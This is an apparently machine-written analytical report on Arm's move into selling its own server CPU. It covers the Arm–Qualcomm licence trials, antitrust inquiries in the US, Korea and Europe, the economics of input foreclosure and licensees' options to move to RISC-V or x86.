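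Goldman Sachs kept its "sell" rating and a target price of $160. It said investors would now watch AGI CPU supply, the phone market and the outlook for royalties. A "sell" rating is a judgement about the share price, so Goldman could still think the chip is a good idea. But after the weak quarter, slower royalty growth leaves Arm more dependent on chip sales to meet its targets.

The Chinese financial press has made the complaint about trust most bluntly. The title of 格隆汇's *Arm赚翻了，却要“砸”客户的饭碗* (2026) translates roughly as "Arm is making a fortune, yet it wants to 'smash' its customers' rice bowls", meaning their livelihoods. Child answered in March that Arm would not force any existing customer to switch to its chips. That promise protects a licensee's choice of product, but it would not stop Arm from selling the AGI CPU to the licensee's own customers.

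## What did the Qualcomm trial show about Arm's treatment of a licensee?

In October 2026 a federal jury in Delaware found that Arm had broken its licence agreement with Qualcomm and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business with Meta. The jury rejected four of Qualcomm's other claims and awarded it $2. The two companies had been in court since 2022 over processor cores that Qualcomm developed after buying a start-up. The dispute began years before Arm announced a chip of its own, and the evidence made public so far concerns royalties more than the AGI CPU.

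### Qualcomm buys Nuvia

Nuvia, a start-up led by former Apple engineers, was designing an Arm server processor. It signed an architecture licence with Arm in September 2019, according to *Memorandum Opinion* (Noreika, 2025), a ruling by Maryellen Noreika, the judge in both lawsuits between Arm and Qualcomm. A company that bought Nuvia could not take over this licence without Arm's consent. Qualcomm already had its own architecture licence, signed in May 2013.

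Qualcomm announced its purchase of Nuvia in January 2021 and completed it in March. It cancelled Nuvia's server chip and put the engineers to work on other processors. Arm offered to approve the transfer of Nuvia's designs if Qualcomm accepted the terms of Nuvia's licence, including its royalty rates. Qualcomm refused and told Arm it would work under its own licence.

Arm stood to earn less that way. An internal Arm message from the time described Qualcomm's existing licence as "reasonably bombproof". In another, Arm's chief executive was angry that "we set up a route for Qualcomm to collapse the payments to Arm".

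Arm ended Nuvia's licence on 1 March 2022 and sued Qualcomm and Nuvia on 31 August. It asked the court to make them stop using any technology developed under that licence and destroy it. In Arm's view, this included Oryon, the family of cores that Qualcomm now uses in its own chips. In its statement on the lawsuit, Arm accused Qualcomm of continuing to develop technology under licences that had ended, and said it was acting to protect its partners as well as itself.

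### The first trial

The jury heard Arm's case in December 2024 and had to answer three questions. Judge Noreika ruled on the companies' objections to the result in September 2025.

| Question | Jury, December 2024 | Judge, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Nuvia break its licence? | Could not agree | Ruled for Nuvia |
| Did Qualcomm break Nuvia's licence? | Arm had not proved it | Upheld the jury |
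| Does Qualcomm's own licence cover its processors with Nuvia designs? | Yes | Upheld the jury |

Qualcomm's witnesses testified that work on the first of the disputed processors began in July 2021, four months after Qualcomm bought Nuvia. Arm answered that Nuvia's earlier work could not have been done under Qualcomm's licence, and a Qualcomm witness acknowledged this. Both sides had agreed that the contracts were ambiguous, so the jury could choose between their readings. Qualcomm had never signed Nuvia's licence and had refused to take it over.

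Arm lost the remaining question because it had not proved any harm. It argued that unlicensed use of its technology damaged its whole licensing system, but it called no other licensees to support this and declined to disclose its contracts with them. It also argued that it had lost royalties, but Noreika had already excluded that theory because Arm had not shown that it disclosed the theory to the other side before the trial.

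Arm appealed on 1 October 2025, and the appeal was still pending when Qualcomm filed its quarterly accounts in July 2026. For now, Qualcomm keeps the right to sell processors with the disputed cores.

### Arm threatens to end Qualcomm's licence

On 22 October 2024, eight weeks before the first trial, Arm sent Qualcomm a formal notice of breach. According to the July filing, Qualcomm (2026), Arm used the notice to accuse Qualcomm of marketing products with the disputed cores, asking Arm for support and verification for more of them, and suing Arm for breach of contract. Arm said it would have the right to end the licence if Qualcomm did not fix the alleged breaches within 60 days.

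The notice period ended on 21 December, one day after the jury found that the licence covered the disputed processors. Arm withdrew the notice on 8 January 2025 and said it had no current plan to end the licence, though it reserved its rights while the litigation continued.

Qualcomm never lost its licence. But a threat to cancel its licence puts a licensee under pressure before any court has ruled, because customers have to consider whether it will still be able to supply them. Arm may have sincerely believed that Qualcomm was in breach, but the notice also gave Arm more bargaining power just before a trial.

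### What a licensee needs after signing

An architecture licensee designs its own core, but Arm decides what that core must do. Arm sets out the rules in a reference manual of several thousand pages, which it revises to add instructions and correct mistakes.

Licensees also use the Arm Compliance Kit to help check that a core follows the architecture's rules. A compliance test runs a short sequence of instructions on the new core and compares the result with what those rules require. For example, dividing a whole number by zero gives zero on a 64-bit Arm processor, whereas an x86 processor reports an error. An Arm core that did anything else could crash programs that work on every other Arm chip.

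Engineers normally begin testing on a simulated core, when mistakes are still easy to correct. If a test fails, the fault may be in the core or in the test, so licensees also need Arm's patches. Without a patch, they might spend weeks looking for a nonexistent fault or dismiss a real one. Once a factory has started making the chip, fixing a hardware fault can take several more months.

Arm's tests provide an outside check on a licensee's core. A company as experienced as Qualcomm will have many tests of its own, but engineers who misunderstand the manual when they design a core may make the same mistake when they write the tests.

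Arm could hurt a licensee by responding slowly, without refusing it anything outright. Suppose a licensee plans to start production in January and the tests arrive three months late. It can wait and lose three months of sales from a chip that may be competitive for only two years, or go ahead and risk making a faulty chip.

Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* reports Qualcomm's allegation that Arm deliberately withheld the compliance kit and software patches. Arm denied breaking the contract. Its 2024 notice treated Qualcomm's requests for verification as a breach in themselves, which suggests one possible reason for withholding help. If the cores had been unlicensed, Arm could have argued that it had no duty to help test them. That argument became much weaker when the first jury found that they were licensed.

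### The second trial

Qualcomm filed its own lawsuit on 18 April 2024 and added to it several times. In January 2026 it filed an almost identical complaint against a second company in the Arm group, and the court combined the two cases.

The trial opened in Wilmington on 5 October 2026 and lasted five days. The jury gave its verdict on 13 October. It rejected four of Qualcomm's six claims and awarded $1 on each of the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026).

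| Qualcomm's claim | First raised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arm broke the architecture licence | April 2024 | Qualcomm won $1 |
| Arm intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business with Meta | Apparently December 2024 | Qualcomm won $1 |
| Arm broke a separate technology licence by not offering reasonable prices and terms | June 2025 | Apparently rejected |
| Three further claims, which news reports do not identify | Unclear | Rejected |
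| Arm did not negotiate certain licence terms in good faith | March 2026 | Apparently left to the judge |

News reports don't list all six claims. Tom's Hardware mentions unreasonable licensing terms among Qualcomm's accusations at the trial, so that claim was probably one of the four that failed. The other three may have restated the same complaints under different legal theories, which is common in lawsuits.

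It is also unclear what the jury considered a breach of the architecture licence. It was most likely the withholding of test materials, since the lawsuit began with a complaint about missing deliverables. But Qualcomm later added a complaint about Arm's attempt to end the licence, and the jury could have meant that instead.

An award of $1 is called nominal damages, which a court can award when a claimant proves a wrong but not a measurable loss. The jurors seem to have believed Qualcomm's account of Arm's conduct but not its claimed losses.

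In the first lawsuit, Arm did not ask for nominal damages until after the trial, and Judge Noreika refused. She ruled that harm is essential to a breach of contract claim under California law, which also governs Qualcomm's licence. Arm could now argue that a $1 award means Qualcomm also failed to prove harm. Qualcomm could reply that the jury found real harm but couldn't quantify it.

### What happened with Meta

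In 2024, Arm threatened to end Qualcomm's licence. Qualcomm alleged that Arm leaked the threat to the media while Qualcomm was negotiating a chip deal with Meta, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Qualcomm, Arm head to court again in high-stakes contract dispute* (2026).

Such a leak could damage a deal because a company that builds a product around a processor expects to buy that processor for years. If its supplier might lose the right to make the chip within 60 days, another supplier looks safer, even if the threat is never carried out.

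Arm said that the deals Qualcomm claimed to have lost were speculative and that Arm had not damaged them. It also argued that Qualcomm could not seek damages for a leak because Qualcomm had leaked private details of antitrust investigations into Arm. The jury still found that Arm had interfered intentionally, though Arm's argument that the deals were speculative may help explain the $1 award.

Reports of the trial do not specify which chip Meta was considering. Design & Reuse's *Qualcomm Wins Key Claims Against Arm, but Damages Total Just $2* says Arm interfered with the commercialization of Qualcomm's Oryon processors, so the deal probably involved a chip with Oryon cores. Meta needs processors for its data centres, headsets and smart glasses.

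The type of chip matters because Arm and Meta had been working on the AGI CPU, a server processor, since 2023. *Jury finds Arm guilty in licensing breach, Qualcomm awarded just $2* (Diaz, 2026) places the interference in 2024. Arm therefore had a direct interest in seeing Qualcomm's talks with Meta fail if they were about a server processor, but much less to gain if they were about headsets.

After its 2025 court victory, Qualcomm (2025) said its own lawsuit also concerned conduct meant to favour Arm's products over those of its partners. But no published finding connects the interference to the AGI CPU or suggests that Meta chose Arm's chip because of it.

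The word "intentionally" doesn't show that Arm wanted Meta's business for itself either. Under California law, a company can interfere intentionally if it knows that disruption is practically certain, even if disruption is not its aim. If the jury used that standard, it could have reached its verdict without deciding what Arm's motive was. The dates suggest a possible motive, but they are weak evidence that Arm acted on it.

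### Could Qualcomm stop paying royalties?

The $2 award may matter less than the case's effect on Qualcomm's royalty payments to Arm. Qualcomm says a clause in its licence would let it stop paying royalties for up to five years if Arm broke the agreement. Reuters reported that the payments could be worth billions of dollars.

If "billions" means $2 billion over the five years, Arm would lose $400 million a year, or about 14% of its total royalties at the average quarterly rate for June and September. At the margin it expects on the AGI CPU, Arm would need another $1 billion of chip sales a year to make up the loss.

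Before the trial, Noreika was considering whether to strike the clause from the contract. Striking it would limit Qualcomm to ordinary damages. Reuters did not give the legal grounds, but one possibility is that the clause amounts to a penalty. California courts can refuse to enforce a clause that sets compensation in advance if it was unreasonable when the parties signed the contract.

Arm could point out that Qualcomm wants to be excused from billions of dollars in payments over a breach that a jury valued at $1. Qualcomm could answer that the harm from missing test materials is hard to measure, which is a good reason to agree on a remedy in advance. A court would look mainly at what was reasonable when the contract was signed, so the jury's award should not decide the question by itself.

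If the clause survives, Noreika must still decide whether the breach the jury found is enough to trigger it, and how long Qualcomm may stop paying. A full five-year suspension that began in January 2027 would last until January 2032. The licence runs through 2033, so Qualcomm could use Arm's instruction set without paying these royalties for most of the remaining term.

The judge had not yet ruled on the suspension when EE Times covered the case on 22 October, in a report that Design & Reuse carried. No later ruling is known.

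Noreika also had to decide, without a jury, whether Arm negotiated in good faith over the next version of its technology. That issue may matter more to Qualcomm's engineers than the royalties, because a core takes years to design and they need to know well in advance which version of the instruction set they can use and on what terms.

### Two claims of victory

Both companies claimed to have won. HardverFokusz's *Elmarasztalták az Armot a Qualcomm elleni perben* (2026) explains that Qualcomm sees the verdict as confirmation that Arm broke the contract, a finding it needs to use the royalty clause. Arm had argued that Qualcomm had not proved significant financial harm, and it could point to the four rejected claims and an award too small to affect its accounts.

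Qualcomm has the better case on Arm's conduct. A finding of breach is serious for a company whose business depends on licensing, and a finding of intentional interference with a customer is worse. Arm has so far won on money. Its shares fell only 1% after the trial, which suggests that investors either expected the judge to reject the royalty suspension or had already allowed for it.

### What other licensees can learn from it

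Before the second trial, Futurum Group's *Litigation SITREP* argued that the dispute could affect all of Arm's licensees. An effect on future contracts is more plausible than one on existing contracts. A jury's verdict does not bind a court in another company's case, and the 2024 jury had to interpret wording that Arm and Qualcomm agreed on in 2013. Amazon's or Nvidia's contract may be worded quite differently.

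The trials also revealed little about how Arm treats its other licensees. Arm refused to produce its contracts with them in the first case, so outsiders can't tell whether it delivers their test materials on time or has threatened to end their licences. None of them seems to have brought a similar lawsuit. They may have had no reason to, or may have settled their disagreements privately.

Qualcomm's relationship with Arm was also unusual. Qualcomm had bought a company whose licence Arm refused to transfer on Qualcomm's terms, and Arm expected to lose a lot of royalty income as a result. Microsoft, which builds its server chips around Arm's own subsystems, has given Arm no comparable reason for a dispute.

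Nvidia is the licensee most like Qualcomm, since it also designs its own cores and so presumably needs much the same compliance tests and patches. A delay to the successor of Nvidia's Vera processor could help Arm sell AGI CPUs, an incentive Arm did not have when its dispute with Qualcomm over Nuvia began. Arm would not necessarily cause such a delay, because Nvidia pays it royalties and would probably notice quickly.

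Companies that license finished cores, such as Amazon and Google, rely less on the compliance kit because Arm has already tested the core. But they depend on Arm for the core itself, so a late delivery would hold them up even more.

Going to court would be slow for any of these companies. Qualcomm waited 30 months from its first complaint to a verdict, longer than the two years between Microsoft's first two Cobalt chips. By the time a licensee won a similar case, it would probably have missed a product generation, and it might still be unable to prove how much it had lost.

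A clause that suspends royalties could be a much stronger deterrent, because a breach becomes expensive for Arm even when the licensee cannot measure the damage. Whether other licensees have such a clause is not public. If Noreika enforces Qualcomm's clause, other licensees will have good reason to ask for the same protection when they renew, though Arm will also have good reason to refuse.

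## What are competition authorities investigating?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining whether Arm will use its licences to hold back companies that compete with its own chips, according to news reports based on unnamed sources. South Korea's regulator has confirmed an investigation, and Qualcomm has complained to the European Commission. None of the three authorities has publicly accused Arm of breaking the law. Qualcomm began complaining before Arm announced the AGI CPU, but the chip makes Qualcomm's main argument more plausible, because Arm can now gain sales when a licensee's product is late or expensive.

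### What is confirmed

Bloomberg Law's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) reported the US investigation on 15 May, and Free Malaysia Today's *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* gives the fullest account. According to Bloomberg's sources, the FTC wants to know whether Arm will refuse to license CPU designs, or license worse ones, while it develops more chips of its own. They said the FTC had notified Arm earlier in the year and told it to preserve documents. The FTC and Arm declined to comment.

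A demand to preserve documents requires a company to keep files that investigators may want later. It comes early in an inquiry and doesn't mean the FTC has found anything wrong. The agency can then require documents and testimony, and later sue, settle or drop the matter, sometimes without telling the public. By early December 2026 it had apparently announced none of these outcomes, so the inquiry is probably still open.

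Arm acknowledges in its annual report that antitrust regulators have investigated it from time to time, but names none of them. In its July quarterly report, Arm (2026) again named no regulator and said it did not expect pending legal matters to cause material financial harm. That is a judgement about likely costs, which are hard to estimate before anyone has brought charges.

There is stronger evidence for the Korean investigation. In November 2025, officials from the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) inspected Arm's Seoul office unannounced. The KFTC declined to comment when Bloomberg first reported the inspection, but *Arm faces South Korean antitrust probe following Qualcomm's complaint* (Lee, 2025) reported the next day that the KFTC had confirmed it. *South Korea antitrust regulators inspect Arm's office in Seoul* (Sisco) notes that the KFTC often inspects offices to collect documents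 and interview staff, though such a visit does show that an inquiry has become more serious.

A formal Korean case begins when the KFTC's investigators send the company an examiner's report setting out the accusations. Telecompaper's *Korea opens formal antitrust case against Google over app store practices* describes one that Google received. No such report about Arm has become public.

Less is known about Europe, where the European Commission has apparently announced no proceedings against Arm. Bloomberg dates Qualcomm's complaint to the Commission to 2024, while Tom's Hardware says Qualcomm complained to the Korean, American and European authorities in March 2025, which may be when the complaints became public. Anyone can complain to the Commission, and it can reject a complaint without opening a case.

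| Authority | Official confirmation | Known only from unnamed sources | Public charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FTC | None | The inquiry, its subject and the demand to preserve documents | None |
| Korea's KFTC | The investigation and the Seoul inspection | Details of what investigators are looking for | None |
| European Commission | None | Qualcomm's complaint and its contents | None |

### Qualcomm's allegations and Arm's reply

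Qualcomm argues that Arm led the industry to depend on its technology by licensing it openly for more than 20 years, and is now restricting access to make more money from its own chips. Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm, in its European complaint, accused Arm of trying to limit licences and of withholding key technology. Qualcomm has also cited the March launch as a reason to fear further restrictions.

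The complaints are confidential. In 2024 court filings, Qualcomm linked Arm's behaviour to its purchase by SoftBank and the failed sale to Nvidia, saying that Arm then turned to anticompetitive conduct to raise profits.

Arm called the allegation baseless and "nothing more than a desperate and underhanded attempt to obtain leverage" in a commercial dispute. Qualcomm does stand to gain, because an investigation puts pressure on Arm while the two companies argue about royalties and future licences. But the allegation could still be true, and authorities often learn about restrictions from the companies harmed by them.

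The October verdict that Arm broke Qualcomm's licence and interfered with its business makes Qualcomm's account more credible. However, reports of the verdict mention no finding that Arm broke competition law, and a company can break a contract without harming competition in the wider market.

Other licensees have been friendlier in public. AMD's Forrest Norrod said the competition "keeps us on our toes", but AMD's server processors use x86, so its reaction is weak evidence of how licensees that depend on Arm feel. Amazon and Google depend on Arm much more, so their friendly statements are better evidence, but they also have reason to stay on good terms with a supplier. Investigators can ask them for internal emails and question their staff in confidence.

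### Three tests for input foreclosure

Competition economists call the feared behaviour input foreclosure, which means that a supplier tries to win its rivals' sales by refusing to supply something they need or by making it worse. They normally ask whether the supplier can do this, whether it has an incentive to, and whether doing so would harm competition and not just one competitor.

Arm's **ability** to disadvantage a licensee depends on what the licensee needs from it next. Besides delaying cores or technical support, Arm could reserve a useful feature for the AGI CPU or ask for a much higher royalty. An outright refusal would be easy to prove, but delays and poor support are harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering problems. Arm would have little power over a company that could quickly switch to another instruction set.

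**Incentive** depends on whether Arm would earn more from extra chip sales than it lost in royalties and licence fees. Because a royalty is much smaller than the profit on a chip, Arm may not need to win many of the sales its licensees lose.

The effect on competition depends largely on how an authority defines the market. If the market includes all server CPUs, buyers can still turn to Intel and AMD, so damage to one Arm licensee may barely change prices. If it includes only CPUs that run Arm software, every seller depends on Arm. Qualcomm's argument about reliance supports this narrower definition, which may be realistic for several years for a company that has moved all its programs to Arm. But a new customer choosing its first servers can buy either Arm or x86.

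Arm's position is strongest in phones, nearly all of which use its instruction set, but it has announced no phone processor of its own that it could favour over its licensees' chips. It does have its own server chip, but faces strong competition from x86 in that market. An authority would therefore find it easier to show that Arm is dominant in phones, but easier to show a motive for favouring its own chip in servers. It could try to connect the two markets, for instance by arguing that a licensee needs income from phone chips to pay for a server design, but that would take more evidence.

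### When would restriction pay?

Suppose Arm makes a licensee's chip late and the licensee loses a sale. Arm loses a royalty of rV, where r is the royalty rate and V is the value of the licensee's chip. If the customer buys an AGI CPU instead, Arm earns mP, its gross margin multiplied by its price. Only a share s of the lost sales comes to Arm, so restriction pays when

s × mP > rV, or s > rV ÷ mP

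With equal prices, a 5% royalty and a 50% margin, the right-hand side is 10%, so Arm would make more money if more than one in ten of the lost customers bought its chip. At the 40% margin it expects on the first generation, it would need more than one in eight.

The next table applies this to a licensee that loses sales of 100,000 chips at $5,000 each, with the 50% margin.

| Share of lost sales that Arm wins | AGI CPUs sold | Gross profit gained | Royalties lost | Net result for Arm |
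|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | $12.5 million | $25 million | −$12.5 million |
| 10% | 10,000 | $25 million | $25 million | 0 |
| 30% | 30,000 | $75 million | $25 million | +$50 million |

The threshold is lowest for the licensees that pay Arm the least per chip. At an assumed 2% royalty for an architecture licence, Arm would need to win 4% of the lost sales, compared with 20% for a compute subsystem with a 10% royalty. On this calculation, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which design their own cores, have more to fear than Microsoft.

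Some lost customers would also choose another licensee's Arm chip, on which Arm would collect a royalty. If 40% did so at the same royalty rate and chip price, Arm would lose only 60% of the royalties, and the 10% threshold would fall to 6%.

Whether Arm could reach these shares depends on the size of its chip business. A common starting assumption is that customers lost by one supplier divide among the others in proportion to market share. If Arm had 15% of the server CPU market and the restricted licensee had 20%, Arm would win 15 ÷ 80, or about 19%, of the lost sales, well above 10%. Arm's share today is close to zero, so on this assumption it would win almost none of them. But customers with Arm software might be more likely than average to choose the AGI CPU, because they could keep their programs.

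The current shortage removes most of Arm's short-term incentive to restrict its licensees. Arm already has more demand than it can supply, so delaying a licensee's chip would cost Arm royalties without giving it more chips to sell. The incentive should grow towards the end of the decade, if supply loosens and Arm gets near its revenue targets. Investigators in 2026 may therefore find little evidence of restriction even if the risk is real.

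Unlike a refusal, a price rise can be profitable for Arm even if it wins no extra chip sales. A licensee that sells 500,000 chips a year at $5,000 each and pays a 5% royalty would pay Arm $125 million. If Arm raised the rate to 7% and the licensee lost a tenth of its sales, Arm would collect $157.5 million, a gain of $32.5 million even if none of the lost customers bought an AGI CPU. Higher royalties are therefore weak evidence of foreclosure, because a company that only licensed designs might raise them too. An authority would learn more by comparing what Arm charges licensees that compete with its chip with what it charges those that don't.

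### What restrains Arm

The simple threshold leaves out the reaction of other licensees. Suppose Arm gains from restricting one company, but another licensee sees this and leaves. If the second licensee had been paying $175 million a year, as in the earlier example of a large server customer, the threshold in the 100,000-chip case would rise from 10% to 80%:

($25 million + $175 million) ÷ $250 million = 80%

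The $250 million is the gross profit Arm would make if it won every lost sale. If the loss of trust cost Arm more than $225 million a year, restriction would be unprofitable whatever share of those sales Arm won. Arm also depends on a few large customers. According to its annual report, the top five provided about 57% of its revenue in the year to March 2026. That somewhat overstates its dependence on rivals, because the five include SoftBank and Arm China, which sells Arm's licences in China.

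This restraint works only if other licensees find out. They would notice a public refusal at once, but might never hear about a late software patch, since contracts and support requests are private. Even a licensee that did find out would need years to move to x86 or RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use, and Arm could profit from restriction in the meantime.

Long contracts give licensees some protection in the meantime. Arm's licences typically run for several years, and Arm can't cancel one just to sell more of its own chips. But a licensee with rights to today's cores may have to negotiate again for the next generation, when Arm will know which of its own products the licensee's new chip would compete with.

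Competition law matters most in those new negotiations, because contract law usually doesn't oblige a company to sign a contract. The best-known attempt to apply competition law to Arm came before Arm made chips.

### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank in a deal then worth $40 billion. The FTC sued to block the deal on 2 December 2021. It argued that Nvidia's competitors relied on Arm's technology, and that Nvidia could weaken them and would profit from doing so. The FTC expected harm in three markets: computers for driver assistance in cars, advanced networking chips, and Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies. Arm has now entered the third market with the AGI CPU.

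The FTC also objected that Nvidia might have been able to see confidential information licensees gave Arm about their plans, and that the merged company would have had less reason to develop technology that mainly helped Nvidia's rivals. Both concerns apply to Arm's chip business with little change.

Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs openly. Britain's competition authority had already concluded in its own investigation that a promise about future conduct would not solve the problem. The European Commission also opened an in-depth inquiry, and Qualcomm opposed the deal. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022, before the FTC's case to block it came to trial. No judge ruled on the FTC's argument, so the case is a guide to how regulators think but not a binding precedent.

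A merger is also much easier to challenge than a new product. American law lets the FTC block an acquisition that may substantially lessen competition, so in 2021 it could rely on a prediction. Arm did not need approval to sell a chip. To win a monopolization case, the FTC would normally have to show that Arm has monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it, and has used improper means to gain or keep it. The FTC can also act against "unfair methods of competition", which is a broader standard, though how much broader is disputed.

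Arm's entry benefits buyers by giving them one more server chip to choose from, whereas Nvidia's purchase of Arm would have combined it with an existing chip seller without adding a competitor. A court would be reluctant to punish Arm for entering a market, so the FTC would have to identify specific harmful conduct, such as refusing a licence or deliberately delaying a core. This fits Bloomberg's account, in which the inquiry concerns how Arm will treat licensees rather than whether it may sell chips.

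Even a clear refusal to license might be legal in the United States, where courts rarely force a company to deal with its rivals. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case in which the larger of two ski companies in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket that had been profitable for years, apparently accepting a short-term loss to hurt its smaller rival. If Arm ended a long-standing, profitable licence to help the AGI CPU, the FTC could argue that it had done the same. The argument would be much weaker if Arm offered a new core at a high price, since it had never sold that core on other terms.

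In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected the FTC's claim that competition law obliged Qualcomm to license its patents to rival chipmakers. Arm can cite that decision in its defence.

Korea and Europe may be more promising places for Qualcomm's complaint. The KFTC fined Qualcomm 1.03 trillion won ($854 million) over how it licensed patents and sold modem chips (Toh, 2016, *Why South Korea Just Hit Qualcomm with a Record $854 Million Fine*). Like Arm today, Qualcomm licensed technology and sold chips. In Europe, dominant companies have a special responsibility not to damage competition, and in 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to give rival makers of server software the information they needed to work with Windows. But European courts usually allow a company to keep its technology to itself, and Qualcomm would have to show that Arm's technology is indispensable.

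### Possible remedies

If an authority found a problem, it could order Arm to give licensees **equal access**, meaning the same core, documentation and support as its own chip team, on the same date and on fair terms. Dates are fairly easy to check. Equal prices are harder to check, because any royalty Arm's chip team paid would go to Arm itself. A $500 royalty on a $5,000 chip would stay within the company, while a licensee would have to pay that $500 to Arm.

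An authority could test whether an equally efficient licensee could match Arm's price. At a 40% margin, a $5,000 AGI CPU costs $3,000 to make. A licensee with the same production cost and a 10% royalty would need to charge at least $3,333 to cover both, before paying for any development. If Arm charged less than $3,333, it would be squeezing the licensee out. The authority would have to examine Arm's costs regularly, and licensees with different designs would argue about whose costs should count.

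Quality would be even harder to supervise. The Commission's order to Microsoft led to years of argument over whether the documents were complete and what Microsoft could charge for them. In 2008, four years after the order, the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for charging unreasonable prices.

**Internal information barriers** would keep licensees' royalty reports and product plans away from the people at Arm who design, price and sell the AGI CPU. Jack Gold, an analyst quoted by Techstrong.it, asked whether Arm had learned things from its licensees and used them in products that compete with theirs. Arm's quarterly report says licensees must send regular royalty reports with details of their chip sales, and Arm's engineers hear about licensees' products years before launch.

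Barriers of this kind are common in banks and law firms, but Arm would have trouble enforcing one fully. Its core designers need to know what licensees want, and they also supply the core for Arm's chip. Engineers who change teams take what they have learned with them. Complete separation would also remove a benefit, because Arm's chip team can find faults in a core before licensees start using it.

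The problem is greatest at the top of the company, where executives have to divide money and engineers between the licensing and chip businesses. Since April 2026 Haas has also been chief executive of SoftBank Group International, which manages some of SoftBank's other companies. Arm describes that role as limited and part-time and says it has policies to handle conflicts of interest. Because SoftBank also owns Ampere, a barrier inside Arm alone might not be enough.

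An authority could appoint an independent monitor to inspect delivery dates, read support records and settle complaints quickly. This would help licensees that can't see how Arm treats anyone else. But the monitor would need considerable technical knowledge to judge whether a patch was late because it was difficult or because Arm had little interest in finishing it.

**Separating the chip business** from Arm would remove the conflict of interest instead of supervising it. The new company would license Arm's technology like any other customer, and Arm would have no chip of its own to favour. But an authority would need strong evidence of abuse to order this, and a separate company might struggle to pay for its next design. Buyers could then lose a new alternative to Intel and AMD before it had delivered many chips.

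**Fines** are simpler, but they may come too late or be too small. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $490 million for Arm, based on its revenue of $4.92 billion last fiscal year. Korean fines vary widely. In 2023 the KFTC fined Broadcom $13.8 million over a contract it had pressed Samsung to sign in 2020, which required Samsung to buy at least $760 million of parts a year for three years. The fine was 0.6% of the purchases the contract had guaranteed. The Supreme Court upheld it only in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Top court upholds antitrust watchdog's $13.8 mil. fine on Broadcom* (2026).

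## Could Arm's licensees leave?

Arm's licensees could leave, but moving their server chips to another instruction set would take most of them into the 2030s, and none has announced that it will. A licensee can design its own Arm cores, move to RISC-V or go back to x86. Designing its own cores would reduce its dependence on Arm but not end it. RISC-V would end it, but the best RISC-V server chip that researchers have tested is several times slower than Arm's equivalents. x86 processors are fast enough, but Intel and AMD design them, so the licensee would largely give up designing its own chip.

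| Exit | What the licensee must replace | Likely time | Who has started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own Arm cores | The core | 4–6 years to a finished chip | Nvidia, Qualcomm, Fujitsu, Ampere |
| RISC-V | The core, the chip and all compiled software | 2–3 years for a chip with a licensed core, then several more for software | Qualcomm and at least ten Chinese companies |
| x86 | The in-house chip, and software that now exists only for Arm | Months for some programs, years for others | Nvidia, through Intel, alongside its Arm chips |

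The chip times are rough and assume that other companies work about as fast as Arm says it does.

### Designing their own cores

A company with its own cores no longer has to wait for Arm's next design, but developing them can take a long time. Qualcomm bought Nuvia in March 2021 and put its engineers to work on laptop chips first. SemiAccurate's *Qualcomm’s 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) places the first server chip from that work, the Dragonfly C1000, in the second half of 2028. According to Mujtaba's *Qualcomm Claims Single-Core Leadership for Its First Server CPU, the Dragonfly C1000* (2026), it will have more than 250 of Qualcomm's Oryon cores and run at up to 5 gigahertz.

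Lower royalties alone are a weak reason for a licensee to design its own core. Suppose a licensee makes 500,000 server processors a year, worth $5,000 each, and cuts its royalty rate from 5% for an Arm core to an assumed 2% for an architecture licence. It would save $75 million a year, enough to pay 300 engineers $250,000 each, with nothing left for design software or test chips. Designing a core makes more sense if the result is better than Arm's, or if the licensee badly wants control over its schedule.

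Qualcomm already had its own cores when Arm threatened to end its licence in 2024, but it still depended on Arm for compliance tests. Nvidia has sold its shares in Arm, according to Insider Monkey's *Will Selling Chips Strengthen Arm’s Moat or Put It at Risk?* But its next-generation Rigel cores, which Ferreira reported on in July, will again use Arm's instruction set.

However, a company that can design its own Arm cores is better prepared to leave later. Much of a fast core, including the circuits that predict which way a program will branch, hold recent data and decide which instructions can run early, has little to do with the instruction set. Its engineers could reuse many of these ideas in a RISC-V core. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Arm's cores in their server chips, so they would have to build or buy that expertise.

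### What RISC-V offers

RISC-V began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Chip designers pay no royalty for the instruction set, and no company can cancel their right to use it. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, moved to Switzerland so that no single government's export rules could control it, according to Electronic Specifier.

A licensee that moved to RISC-V would still need to design a core or license one from a company such as SiFive, whose founders helped create RISC-V and whose business is much like Arm's old one. If SiFive raised its prices or began to compete with its customers, they could switch to another supplier's RISC-V core and keep most of their software.

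This works only if the two cores support the same instructions. RISC-V lets designers add their own, and software that relies on one company's additions won't run on another company's chip. Huxiu's *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026) names this fragmentation as one of the main problems for RISC-V in China. The industry's answer is RVA23, a standard that lists the features a chip must have to run ordinary operating systems and programs.

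The choice of suppliers has also shrunk. Chips and Cheese's *SiFive’s First Server Platform* notes that Qualcomm bought the RISC-V designer Ventana and that another, Condor Computing, has shut down. Tenstorrent and Akeana, however, have sent new designs to be manufactured.

### How fast are RISC-V servers?

The best recent comparison covers the SG2044, a 64-core chip from the Chinese company Sophgo. In *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing*, Venieri, Madella and colleagues (2026) call it the most advanced high-core-count RISC-V server processor on the market. They tested it against a pair of Nvidia's Arm-based Grace chips and a pair of Intel Xeons, using the same compiler and largely the same software on all three machines.

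| Test | SG2044, 64 cores | Grace, 144 cores | Xeon 8480+, 112 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a large set of equations, billion operations a second | 294 | 2,818 | 5,210 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 107 | 662 | 409 |
| Simulating airflow around a car, seconds | 285 | 34 | 45 |
| Peak average power, watts | About 95 | About 500 | About 1,000 |

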